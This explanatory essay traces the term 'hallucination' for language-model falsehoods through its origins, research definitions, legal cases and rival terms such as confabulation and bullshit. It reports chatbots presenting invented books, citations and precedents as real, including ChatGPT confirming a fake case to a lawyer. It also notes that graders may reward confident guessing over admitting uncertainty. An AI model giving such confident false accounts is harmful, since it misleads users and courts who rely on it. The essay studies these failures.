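# "Hallucination": the disputed name for fluent false output from language models

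## What does "hallucination" mean, and how did the word reach chatbots?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. One user asked ChatGPT about "Harold Coward's idea of dynamic canonicity". Coward is a real scholar of religion, but the question was meant to trick ChatGPT. It answered that Coward had written a book, *Dynamic Canonicity: A Model for Biblical and Theological Interpretation*, which argued that religious principles are constantly changing. No such book exists, but ChatGPT still described it as real when the user pressed further.

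Earlier, researchers in computer vision used the word for something they wanted their programs to do, and researchers in translation and summarising used it for a fault rather different from the one in the Coward case. Critics now want to replace it, some because it makes machines sound human or understates their makers' responsibility. The proposed replacements ("confabulation", "fabrication", "bullshit") each imply an account of what goes wrong inside the model, and judging those accounts requires a rough idea of how developers build models.

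### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers take a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that follows, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a well-trained model will put most of its probability on "Canberra" and probably a little on "Sydney", since people write both. Because the penalty depends only on which word the text contains, a web page with the wrong capital moves the parameters in the same way as a page with the right one.

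The program writes by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text, and computing the probabilities for the next one. The process is the same whether the book it describes is real or invented. The program can always draw another token, and it produces "I don't know" the same way, as a string of tokens with its own probability.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers. Then people or automatic graders score the model's own answers, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whether a model guesses or declines to answer therefore depends a good deal on what the graders reward. OpenAI's explanation of hallucination relies heavily on this point.

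### Parsers, fingerprints and faces

The word "hallucination" is much older than language models. For *Why "Hallucination"?* (2024), Joshua Pearson, a scholar of media and science fiction, read the early technical reports and found two separate histories of the term, one in text processing and one in image processing.

The use of "hallucination" for programs that process text starts in Cambridge in 1982. Tait's doctoral thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, described Scrabble, a program that summarised short texts by comparing them with stored predictions about familiar topics. An earlier program, FRUMP, also checked whether a text followed one of its ready-made patterns. According to Pearson, Tait complained that FRUMP could find a pattern that was not there. It would "see in the incoming text a text which fits its expectations", regardless of the actual content, and Tait called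 this "the hallucination of matches".

*Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*, a conference paper by Tait from the same year, shows how Scrabble guarded against choosing the wrong pattern. In its example story, Jack picks a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in his basket, pays and goes home. The word "tuna" makes the program load three bundles of predictions, for eating in a restaurant, shopping at a supermarket and preparing a meal in a kitchen. Scrabble then discards any bundle that has missed more of the story than it has predicted. It discards the restaurant bundle after the first sentence and the kitchen bundle after the third, which leaves the supermarket bundle.

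Tait's other complaint about FRUMP, in the passage that Pearson quotes, was that he could not call a system robust if it produced complete misreadings and gave no sign of difficulty. Forty years before ChatGPT, he was making a case for abstention, since he thought it better for a system to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text.

In image processing, hallucination was the goal. Eric Mjolsness, a doctoral student of the physicist John Hopfield at Caltech, wanted a neural network that would clean up fingerprint images. Prints are matched by the points where ridges branch or end, and noise can create false ones when sweat pores leave holes in the ridges or stray bridges join neighbouring ridges. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) planned the work in two stages. The network would first produce clean, fingerprint-like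 patterns from random input. He would then modify it so that, given a real, noisy print, it produced a clean pattern close to that print. He called the first stage "hallucination" because its output looked like a fingerprint but did not come from a real finger. The second stage was harder, and he got it to work on one-dimensional slices through idealised prints but did not achieve a satisfactory network for whole images.

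Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade, at Carnegie Mellon University, used the word for sharpening pictures of faces from surveillance cameras. Their technical report, *Hallucinating Faces* (1999), described a way to raise the resolution four to eight times in each direction. They wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". For each pixel it has to fill in, the program searches a set of training faces for the one that most resembles the blurred input at that spot. It copies that face's fine detail, then computes the picture that best fits both the copied detail and the blurred original. In the conference version, also titled *Hallucinating Faces* (2000), they merged three images of 12 by 16 pixels into one of 96 by 128. They acknowledged that the input held little evidence for the eyebrows and lips that appeared in the result.

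Baker and Kanade reported that their method did worse than ordinary interpolation on a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, because it supplied the detail of faces. It also added no new information about the person in the picture, but they expected viewers of the sharpened image to be much more confident about whether they had seen that person before. Neither researcher treated this as a danger, though a reader who has encountered an invented citation might. Two years later, in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), they used the word to name a technique, "a hallucination or recogstruction algorithm".

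The two fields used the word differently. Tait used it for an occasional failure, while Mjolsness, like Baker and Kanade, used it for a process and all its output, good or bad. Pearson found no citation of Mjolsness in the 1999 report and concluded that computer scientists coined the word more than once. Many people suspect that the AI industry chose "hallucination" to make its products' errors sound excusable. Pearson was drawn to that theory but abandoned it as an account of the word's origin, because nobody was selling chatbots in 1982 or 1985. This history doesn't settle whether the word serves the industry now.

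### From fake web addresses to broken translations

The linguist Ben Zimmer, writing in *The Wall Street Journal*, had traced the AI sense to a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. The AI sense is about thirty years older than the post, but the post is an early case of the word being applied to text invented by a language model. Karpathy had trained a small neural network to predict Wikipedia articles one character at a time. When it produced a Yahoo web address that did not exist, he commented that the model had "just hallucinated it". He used the same word for pages of algebraic geometry, with lemmas and an omitted proof, that another network produced after training on a textbook. The output amused him and misled nobody, since nobody had asked the networks a question, so his usage is closer to Mjolsness's than to Tait's. Years later he extended the idea by calling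 language models "dream machines".

Translation researchers gave the word a more negative meaning. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". To test for these, they took a sentence that the system translated well, inserted one extra token, and had the system translate it again. If the new translation had almost no words in common with the old one, they counted it as a hallucination.

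The details here come second-hand from *Hallucination*, a summary by the technical blogger anwarvic. The extra token could be common, rare, of middling frequency or a punctuation mark, and the researchers could put it at the start of the sentence, in the middle, or near or at the end. Some of the resulting translations were grammatical but had nothing to do with the input. Others repeated themselves in a loop, stayed largely in German, or jumped to the end of the sentence. With the simplest way of choosing output words, the researchers found a token that broke the translation of 73 per cent of the German test sentences. With beam search, which keeps several candidate translations in play, they did so for 48 per cent. These percentages measure how often a deliberate search found a damaging token, not how often the system failed in ordinary use.

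Systems could also go wrong when nobody had tampered with the input. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Raunak and colleagues reported a German sentence that said certain things come to light only if the checks are rigorous. The English translation began "blood alone moves the wheel of history". The example came from a set of five models trained for the study. For four of them, the team had deliberately added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 good ones in the training data.

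One kind of spoiled data repeated the same few German sentences, each time paired with a different, unrelated English sentence. The model trained on it produced looping text for 76 per cent of those German sentences. The usual measure of translation quality did not reveal this defect, because the model scored 34.0 on an ordinary test set, against 33.7 for the model trained on clean data.

The same study repeated the extra-token test on two groups of 100 training sentences. One group held the sentences that the model had most nearly memorised, meaning those it translated much worse if they were missing from its training data. The other came from the remaining sentences. Adding a token caused hallucinations in 42 sentences from the first group and 2 from the second. For translation, at least, this links the fault to how a model stores its training examples, which the word "hallucination" does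 not suggest.

Computer vision researchers also began using the word in its negative sense, alongside their field's own positive one. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach and colleagues studied programs that describe photographs and sometimes mention things that are not in them. They proposed a measure, CHAIR, with two versions: the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the picture, and the share of sentences that mention at least one absent object. If a caption reads "a dog with a frisbee beside a bench" and the photograph shows the dog and the bench but no frisbee, the caption scores one third on the first version and counts as a failed sentence on the second. To decide what is in a picture, the researchers combined labels that people had drawn on the image with captions people had written for it, because they found that using either source alone overstated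 the number of hallucinations.

### Wrong about the source, or wrong about the world?

Translations, captions and summaries can all be checked against a source text or picture. Researchers working on summarisation distinguished intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which the source can neither support nor refute. Ji and colleagues applied this distinction to image captions in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). Mentioning an object that is definitely not in the picture is an intrinsic hallucination, and mentioning one that nobody could confirm from the picture is an extrinsic one.

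Take a source that consists of one sentence: "Marie Curie received the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry." Three possible summaries come out as follows.

| Summary | Compared with the source | Compared with the world | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911. | Supported | True | No hallucination |
| Curie won the physics prize in 1911. | Contradicted | False | Intrinsic |
| Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won the chemistry prize in 1911. | Birthplace neither supported nor refuted | True | Extrinsic |

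The summary in the third row contains a hallucination even though Curie was born in Warsaw, because the source does not give her birthplace. Maynez and colleagues, whose 2020 study of news summaries did much to establish the distinction, accepted that an extrinsic hallucination could be true. If the source had misprinted the year as 1921, a summary that corrected it would contain an intrinsic hallucination, and one that copied the misprint would not.

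A chatbot that answers a question from its training has no source document, so the old test of comparing the output with its source can't be applied. Later writers kept the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed what the output is compared with. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI's paper of September 2025, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or the outside world. Under that definition, Curie's birthplace is no longer a hallucination. An answer can also match the training data but contradict the outside world, since training data contain errors and a model may repeat one accurately.

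Researchers deal with this confusion by using another pair of terms, faithfulness (agreement with the source or prompt) and factuality (agreement with the world). The Warsaw summary is factual but unfaithful, while the summary that copies the misprint is faithful but not factual. ChatGPT's answer about Harold Coward is not factual, but in a sense it was too faithful to the prompt, since it accepted the question's false premise and built on it.

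The difference affects how to read published error rates. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a news report, cites figures from two tests. A leaderboard from the company Vectara measures faithfulness by checking simple summaries against the original text, and gives hallucination rates of 7 per cent for GPT 5.4 and 3.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. AA-Omniscience checks answers to factual questions against the facts, and gives 4.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Ranking the three models by these numbers would be a mistake because the tests measure different things.

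Researchers outside these two traditions don't agree on the word either. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for papers from 2013 to October 2023 and collected 333 definitions, but found no consistent one. Even within translation, hallucinations were "fluent but irrelevant" in one paper and "abnormal and unrelated" in another. A sentence that keeps repeating itself fits the second description much better than the first. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to condense the definitions for each field, so their comparison between fields is weaker evidence than the collection itself.

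### How the public took up the word

AI companies used "hallucination" in its modern sense, which involves no source text, before most people had tried a chatbot. When Meta released its BlenderBot 2 chatbot in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it explained as "confident statements that are not true". On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific text, with a notice that language models are "prone to hallucinate text". Galactica's errors included citing a fictitious paper by a real researcher. Meta withdrew the model after two days, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

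The word spread quickly after ChatGPT's release. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science before then, and a growing number in medicine and other fields afterwards. Newspapers used the word for every kind of chatbot error, including answers that were merely inconsistent. In 2023 Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense to its entry for "hallucinate", and both Cambridge and Dictionary.com made the verb their word of the year. Dictionary.com reported a 46 per cent rise in searches for it.

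The usage predates Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* reporter whom some coverage from that year credits with it. Roose published his account of an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot on 16 February 2023. Galactica's notice appeared three months earlier, Meta's warning about BlenderBot a year and a half earlier, and Karpathy's blog post almost eight years earlier. Roose had a very large audience, though, and many readers may well have first met the word through him.

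### Invented cases in court

The public's best-known examples of hallucination came from lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger, Roberto Mata, sued the airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyers filed a brief in the federal court in Manhattan that relied on precedents from ChatGPT. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find them. One of Mata's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was. In May 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that six of the decisions appeared to be "bogus", with bogus quotations and bogus citations. In June he imposed a fine of 5,000 dollars.

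Other courts have had to decide who is liable for a chatbot's false statements. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, which the airline's rules did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own mistakes. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT summarised a real lawsuit, in which he had no part, as accusing him of embezzlement. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice on its part. A year later, according to Voss, a Munich court held Google directly liable for harmful falsehoods in the AI summaries above its search results, reasoning that these were Google's "own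 statement".

Invented precedents have become routine. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 United States court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Part of that rise may be because judges and opposing lawyers now know to check. Penalties have also grown. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 over briefs containing fifteen nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

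## Would "confabulation" or "fabrication" be a better word?

### The complaints against "hallucination"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. A program that works only with text has no senses, so it cannot misperceive anything. This is the main reason that Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, give for dropping the word. They argue that the model is simply "making things up".

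The objection is weaker for programs that take in sound or pictures. OpenAI's speech-to-text program Whisper sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, and does so more often when the recording is silent or the speaker is unclear. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, find "hallucination" a reasonable analogy for Whisper's errors, although Whisper doesn't hear as a person does. They reject it for ChatGPT's errors. This distinction will be awkward to maintain now that many chatbots accept speech and images as well as text.

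Other critics worry that the word encourages people to treat a chatbot as a mind. The Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* connects this with the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to credit a program with human thought because it talks like a person. The effect is named after ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s.

Tshilidzi Marwala objects that "hallucination" suggests a chatbot has a mind and can therefore take the blame for its falsehoods. In *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, which United Nations University published in August 2025, he describes the falsehoods as a predictable result of how developers build these systems. He thinks the word "lets developers and companies off the hook" by presenting the falsehoods as a machine's quirk. Air Canada did argue that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes, but the argument relied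 on the chatbot's legal status, and it failed. Marwala's suggested replacements include "model confabulation", which, like "hallucination", comes from the study of the human mind.

Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo argued in the psychiatry journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that the AI usage is stigmatizing because it ties a machine's faults to a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia. They preferred names for specific errors, such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization". They began looking for an alternative by asking GPT-3.5, according to *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, a notice from Nielbo's institute.

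A similar exchange took place in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2023, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported. Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist at the University of Florida, criticised an article by the internist Teva Brender for using "hallucination". He proposed "confabulation", which he thought would avoid stigmatising "both AI and persons who experience hallucinations". This reasoning treats AI as something that can be stigmatised, which humanises it more than "hallucination" does. Brender agreed that doctors should abandon "hallucination" but had doubts about "confabulation". Three weeks later Thornton recommended a different term, "AI misinformation", in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* (Hatem, Simmons and Thornton, 2023).

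In *AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are* (2023), the writer Naomi Klein asked why AI companies didn't call the errors "algorithmic junk" or "glitches". She answered that "hallucination" admits a fault while feeding the myth that the companies are creating a new kind of mind. Pearson showed that the word is too old for the industry to have coined it for that purpose, but he agrees that it now helps the people selling AI, because it presents falsehoods as exceptions in a generally accurate account of the world. Klein's alternative "glitch" would also present them as exceptions.

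### What a confabulating patient does

Critics have proposed many replacements. Maleki and colleagues, whose search for definitions began with 3,753 records, also collected rival terms, including "delusion", "factual errors", "stochastic parroting", "confabulation" and "fabrication". Papers that used these terms often defined them no better than other papers had defined "hallucination". One described fabrication as text that is "cogent but not necessarily true", a definition that also covers much true text. Maleki and colleagues thought three of the terms workable: "fabrication", "hasty generalization" and "stochastic parroting", which means repeating patterns from the training data without understanding them. They were less keen on "confabulation", but it has become the most prominent rival.

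Neuropsychologists use "confabulation" for false memories that a person produces without intending to deceive or knowing that they are false. Benning, in *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, distinguishes it from amnesia, in which a person loses a memory but does not fill the gap, and from delusion, which is a false belief about the outside world. Confabulations can arise in response to a question or spontaneously while the person is talking.

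Confabulation is most common in severe memory disorders such as dementia and Korsakoff's syndrome. De Boer and colleagues describe one explanation, that healthy people have a mental process that compares a recollection with other memories, with what they have already said, and with the task at hand. When this process fails, the person voices the recollection unchecked. The results range from small inaccuracies to long, detailed stories, and they usually make sense within the person's life.

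### Hinton's argument and Marcus's answer

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern neural networks, prefers "confabulation" because he thinks it describes ordinary human memory. In a February 2026 interview on Neil deGrasse Tyson's programme StarTalk, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that language models' errors "shouldn't be called hallucinations". He also said he believed that everybody confabulates constantly, though he then admitted that he had "just made that up".

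His argument starts from the claim that people construct memories rather than retrieve stored records of past events. Experience changes the strengths of the connections between brain cells, and remembering means constructing something plausible from those strengths. The result is usually close to what happened if the event was a few hours ago. If it was several years ago, some details will be right and others wrong, and the person may be equally confident of both.

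Hinton cited the testimony of John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, as a rare case in which someone's memories could be checked. Dean testified under oath about meetings in the Oval Office without knowing that tapes of them existed. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later studied his testimony. Dean had put people in meetings they did not attend and attributed remarks to the wrong speakers, yet he conveyed the truth about the cover-up. Hinton thought Dean was sincerely saying what seemed plausible to him. Hinton said that chatbots, like people, store connection strengths rather than events or strings of words, and make up an answer when someone asks. He concluded that confabulating makes them "much more like people, not less like people".

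The co-host Chuck Nice had said that "confabulations" were "better known as lies". Hinton meant Dean's case to rule out that reading, since he insisted that Dean "wasn't fibbing". But moments before, Hinton had compared today's chatbots to "a not very good expert who occasionally tells fibs".

Hinton had earlier used a less friendly example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks. In a clip that circulated early in 2024, apparently from a talk in Toronto the previous October, Hinton said Marcus believed that the networks paste together text from the web. Hinton argued that they store no text, only connection strengths (also called weights), so Marcus was making up how they work, and "so actually that's a person doing confabulation."

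Hinton's example is poor even on his own terms. Marcus had a published theory about language models, and a person with a mistaken theory isn't filling a gap in memory. If every sincere error counts as confabulation, the word explains very little about chatbots.

Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, replied that he had never said the networks literally store their texts, and that "pastiche" was an analogy. He also pointed to *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, which gave a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing long stretches of articles from short prompts. These examples count against Hinton's flat statement that chatbots don't store strings of words. They weaken his main claim less, because a model that reproduces an article from its weights has still rebuilt it, though very accurately, as a person does when reciting a poem.

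Marcus's better argument was about the errors themselves. ChatGPT had said that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He guessed that it had confused him with Gary Oswalt, the illustrator of *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He wrote that he had never met anyone who made up something so outlandish, except as a joke. Psychologists also know that different mechanisms can produce the same error, so even if people and machines made similar mistakes, that would not show that they remember in the same way.

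Dean misreported meetings that had taken place, but there was no chicken, and there was no book by Harold Coward on dynamic canonicity. Healthy people seldom invent things on that scale. Patients with severe confabulation sometimes do, but Hinton wants to show that chatbots resemble ordinary people, and these patients are not evidence of that.

### How well does "confabulation" fit?

Outwardly, the patient and the model are much alike. Both give a fluent, detailed answer with no sign of doubt, and leading questions make both more prone to error. De Boer and colleagues mention eyewitnesses who "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other. They compare this with asking a chatbot to explain why vaccines cause autism. The trick question about Coward worked in the same way.

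De Boer and colleagues conclude that confabulating patients and language models resemble each other in behaviour but that the mechanisms are "fundamentally different". A patient confabulates about a life he or she has lived, but a language model has no such past, and its "gaps" are things that its training data lacked or its parameters failed to capture.

Brain damage is another difference between human confabulation and a language model's errors. Smith and colleagues note that confabulation often follows injury to the right side of the brain. They liken a language model to a left hemisphere working without the right one's supervision, and suggest that a human could provide that supervision. The analogy is an appealing way to explain why people should check a chatbot's work, but it is not evidence about how the chatbot produces its errors. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, in Undark's *ChatGPT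 Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023), think "confabulation" is the better of the two medical words, but object that both imply a malfunction. A model that invents a citation is choosing likely words, as it always does.

Confabulating patients sincerely believe what they say, and this condition is the hardest to judge for a language model. Hinton has no difficulty with it because he thinks language models have beliefs. In the same interview he described how a network might reason from its beliefs, find an inconsistency and correct itself. Someone who denies that a model believes anything should not call its errors confabulations in the clinical sense. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, also include "bullshitting" among the mental metaphors that do not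 help anyone understand the errors.

"Confabulation" answers the complaint about perception, but it does not clearly answer the complaint about humanising. Brender objected that a word meaning "without the intention of deceit" at least brings the machine to life, because it raises the question of what the machine intends. People would not normally say that a faulty thermometer had no intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues admit that terms from neuroscience risk making models seem human, but they say one advantage of "confabulation" is that it does not imply consciousness. Hinton recommends the word for nearly the opposite reason, which is the likeness between models and people.

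Switching to "confabulation" also does little for patients. Smith and colleagues' list of conditions in which people confabulate includes dementia, brain injury and schizophrenia, the illness that most concerned Østergaard and Nielbo. In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to *NEJM AI*, Vannacci (2026) defends "confabulation" as the better term to borrow and divides it into ordinary and delusional kinds. That division may be useful to clinicians, but it applies a second psychiatric term to language models.

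### The case for "fabrication"

"Fabrication" describes what the model has produced without requiring a theory of its memory. Emsley (2023) argued for the term in *ChatGPT*, an editorial in *Schizophrenia*, the journal he edits, after trying the chatbot on a study of his own. ChatGPT suggested that antipsychotic drugs might affect the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, and gave five supporting references. The first was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus, and he could not trace three of the other four. When he told ChatGPT to check one of the bad references, it apologised and gave him a "correct" version, but that was also wrong, as was the one after it.

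Emsley took his terms from the US government's definition of research misconduct, in which fabrication is making up data or results and falsification is changing or omitting them. These terms distinguish inventing a source from misreporting a real one, while "hallucination" covers both. Both faults were common in early versions of ChatGPT. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whom Emsley cites, checked 115 references in medical articles that ChatGPT had written. They found that 47 per cent were invented, 46 per cent were real but had inaccurate details, and 7 per cent were real and accurate.

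"Fabrication" is precise, but it can suggest intent. People accuse a scientist of fabrication when they think he meant to deceive, and Emsley conceded that "confabulations" would be better if one assumes no malice. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, reserves "fabrication" for sources, data, documents and testimony that do not exist, and adds that the word implies no human-like intent. That definition suits the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* very well, but it doesn't cover a wrong date for a real battle, so "fabrication" can't replace "hallucination" altogether.

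### Who uses which word?

The most important official body to choose "confabulation" is NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation as one of twelve risks and treats "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for the same thing. In a footnote, NIST reports that some commenters think those two words humanise AI, but it does not mention that Brender and others had said the same of "confabulation". NIST defines the term broadly, to include false content that a system presents confidently, output that departs from the prompt, and statements that contradict the system's earlier ones.

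Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" much more narrowly, as *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* explains. They reserve it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in choosing words. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for a little-known chemist's birthday. Ten different wrong dates would be confabulations, but the same wrong date every time would point to a systematic error, perhaps learned from the training data. This test doesn't require deciding what the model believes. The narrower definition also makes confabulation one type of hallucination, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a technical paper from April 2026, uses the two words that way. NIST would call both the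 changing dates and the constant one confabulations, so "confabulation" already has some of the ambiguity of "hallucination".

Elsewhere "hallucination" remains the usual word, including in the dictionaries and in OpenAI's own research. Whether this matters to the public is unknown, because no published experiment seems to have tested whether the name alone changes how much readers trust a chatbot. The closest work is on how answers are displayed. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred and trusted a display that coloured every phrase of an answer according to how factual it was likely to be. So far, the claims that "hallucination" misleads users or excuses companies are supported by argument rather than experiment.

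In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them, not debate linguistics*, the programmer Simon Willison says he thinks the dispute distracts from the more urgent job of warning the public plainly that chatbots make things up. He chose the word "lie" for this warning, though it implies intent more strongly than any of the disputed words.

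## Are language models indifferent to truth, as "ChatGPT is bullshit" argues?

Willison's word "lie" is inaccurate if a liar has to know that what he says is false. Suppose a tourist asks three people for the capital of Australia, and all three answer "Sydney". Ann believes it, so she has made an honest error. Ben knows that the capital is Canberra and wants to mislead the tourist, so he is lying. Carl doesn't know the capital and answers because he wants to seem well travelled. Carl is bullshitting, in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). He would still be bullshitting if he had guessed "Canberra", because his reason for answering had nothing to do with whether the answer was true.

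Ann is honest, meaning she says what she believes, but not truthful, because what she says is false. If she had said "Canberra" to mislead the tourist, she would have been truthful but dishonest. A test that only counts right and wrong answers measures truthfulness, so it doesn't distinguish Ann from Ben or Carl.

According to Frankfurt, liars and bullshitters both pretend to be trying to communicate the truth. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he wrote that the bullshitter hides that the truth of his statements is "of no central interest to him". Frankfurt thought bullshit more corrosive than lying because a liar has to keep track of what is true.

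### Soft and hard bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied Frankfurt's idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They count an utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his or her aims, and soft bullshit otherwise.

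Frankfurt's definition seems to require that intention, but some of his examples lack it. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. She can hardly have meant to deceive him about how well she knew what such a dog feels. Advertisers who link cigarettes with brave cowboys also don't expect anyone to think they believe in the link.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to whether its output is true. If it has intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to continue a text in a convincing, human-sounding way. The program will be right more often than chance because true sentences are often likely continuations, but that doesn't rule out bullshit, since a good human bullshitter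 is often right too.

On its own, the first case, that ChatGPT has no intention of conveying truths, would also make a rock a bullshitter, as Hicks, Humphries and Slater realise. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like assertions, and that its makers designed it to make them convincing. Both cases therefore depend on a claim about design, which describes pretraining much better than post-training, where graders often reward correct answers. They could reply that a model trained this way aims at high grades rather than truth, and some grading schemes do favour confident guesses. But that reply would depend on particular training methods, and they meant their argument to apply to language models in general.

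"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative about hard bullshit. It suggests that training resembles artificial selection, which gives things functions, and some philosophers treat functions as a basis for intentions. ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, so in this loose sense it intends to pass for a being with beliefs and an agenda. The paper also appeals to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and wants. It suggests that treating ChatGPT as trying to seem like a person predicts its errors better than treating it as trying to tell the truth.

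Hicks, Humphries and Slater admit that this part of their case depends on controversial views about minds. It also fits today's chatbots poorly, since most will readily say they are programs. Even if ChatGPT intends nothing, they argue, a person can still be to blame, such as a student who has it write an essay, doesn't care whether the essay is accurate, and wants the marker to think a thoughtful person wrote it.

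"ChatGPT is bullshit" rejects the rival terms because it holds that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. It shares the common complaint that "hallucination" implies perception, and adds that the word suggests something unusual happens when the output is false. It makes the same objection to "confabulation", which implies that a program fills a gap only when it errs and otherwise tries to pass on accurate information. The paper argues that the same process produces true and false statements, so it calls the true ones bullshit as well. It also warns that the wrong word could lead to the wrong fix. If a chatbot were misperceiving its sources, connecting it to real ones should solve the problem, but the paper reported that attempts to do so with search engines and databases had worked poorly. That evidence came from 2023 systems.

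Bergstrom and Ogbunu had reached a similar verdict in Undark fourteen months earlier. They accepted that bullshitting requires an intention the program may not have, but they attributed that intention to the designers, who built the program to impress users without enough care for truth. The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, called this sort of thing "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". This version attributes no mental states to software, but it makes the charge depend on how the company behaved, so if two chatbots produced the same false sentence, it would be bullshit only from the one whose maker was careless.

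### Karpathy's "dream machines"

Andrej Karpathy also holds that true and false outputs come from one process, but he counts this as a strength. In December 2023 he wrote on X that "hallucination is all LLMs [large language models] do" and that "they are dream machines". Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* reported that he thinks of a prompt as starting a dream that usually ends somewhere useful. People say "hallucination" only when the dream ends in a falsehood, but Karpathy, like the early researchers in image processing, applies the word to all the output.

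Karpathy's full post, copied into the forum thread *Rudy Rucker and John Walker on Artificial Intelligence in the Roaring Twenties*, compares language models with search engines. A search engine returns stored documents word for word, so it has no hallucination problem, but Karpathy says it has a "creativity problem" because it can never respond with anything new.

Karpathy can be relaxed about hallucination because he distinguishes the language model from the assistant, a product such as ChatGPT that developers build around it. He wrote that the assistant does have a hallucination problem, "and we should fix it". His suggestions included giving it documents to draw on, comparing several of its answers to the same question, and letting it use tools. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reason from how a language model works to a conclusion about ChatGPT. That reasoning has a gap, because an assistant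 can contain checks that the model alone lacks.

### Can a program be indifferent?

In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) questions whether a program with no attitudes can be indifferent to truth. She adds that speakers normally count as saying something only if they have the right intentions. Wind in the trees, for example, can make the sound "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* likewise objects that "bullshit" presumes an agent with a stance towards truth.

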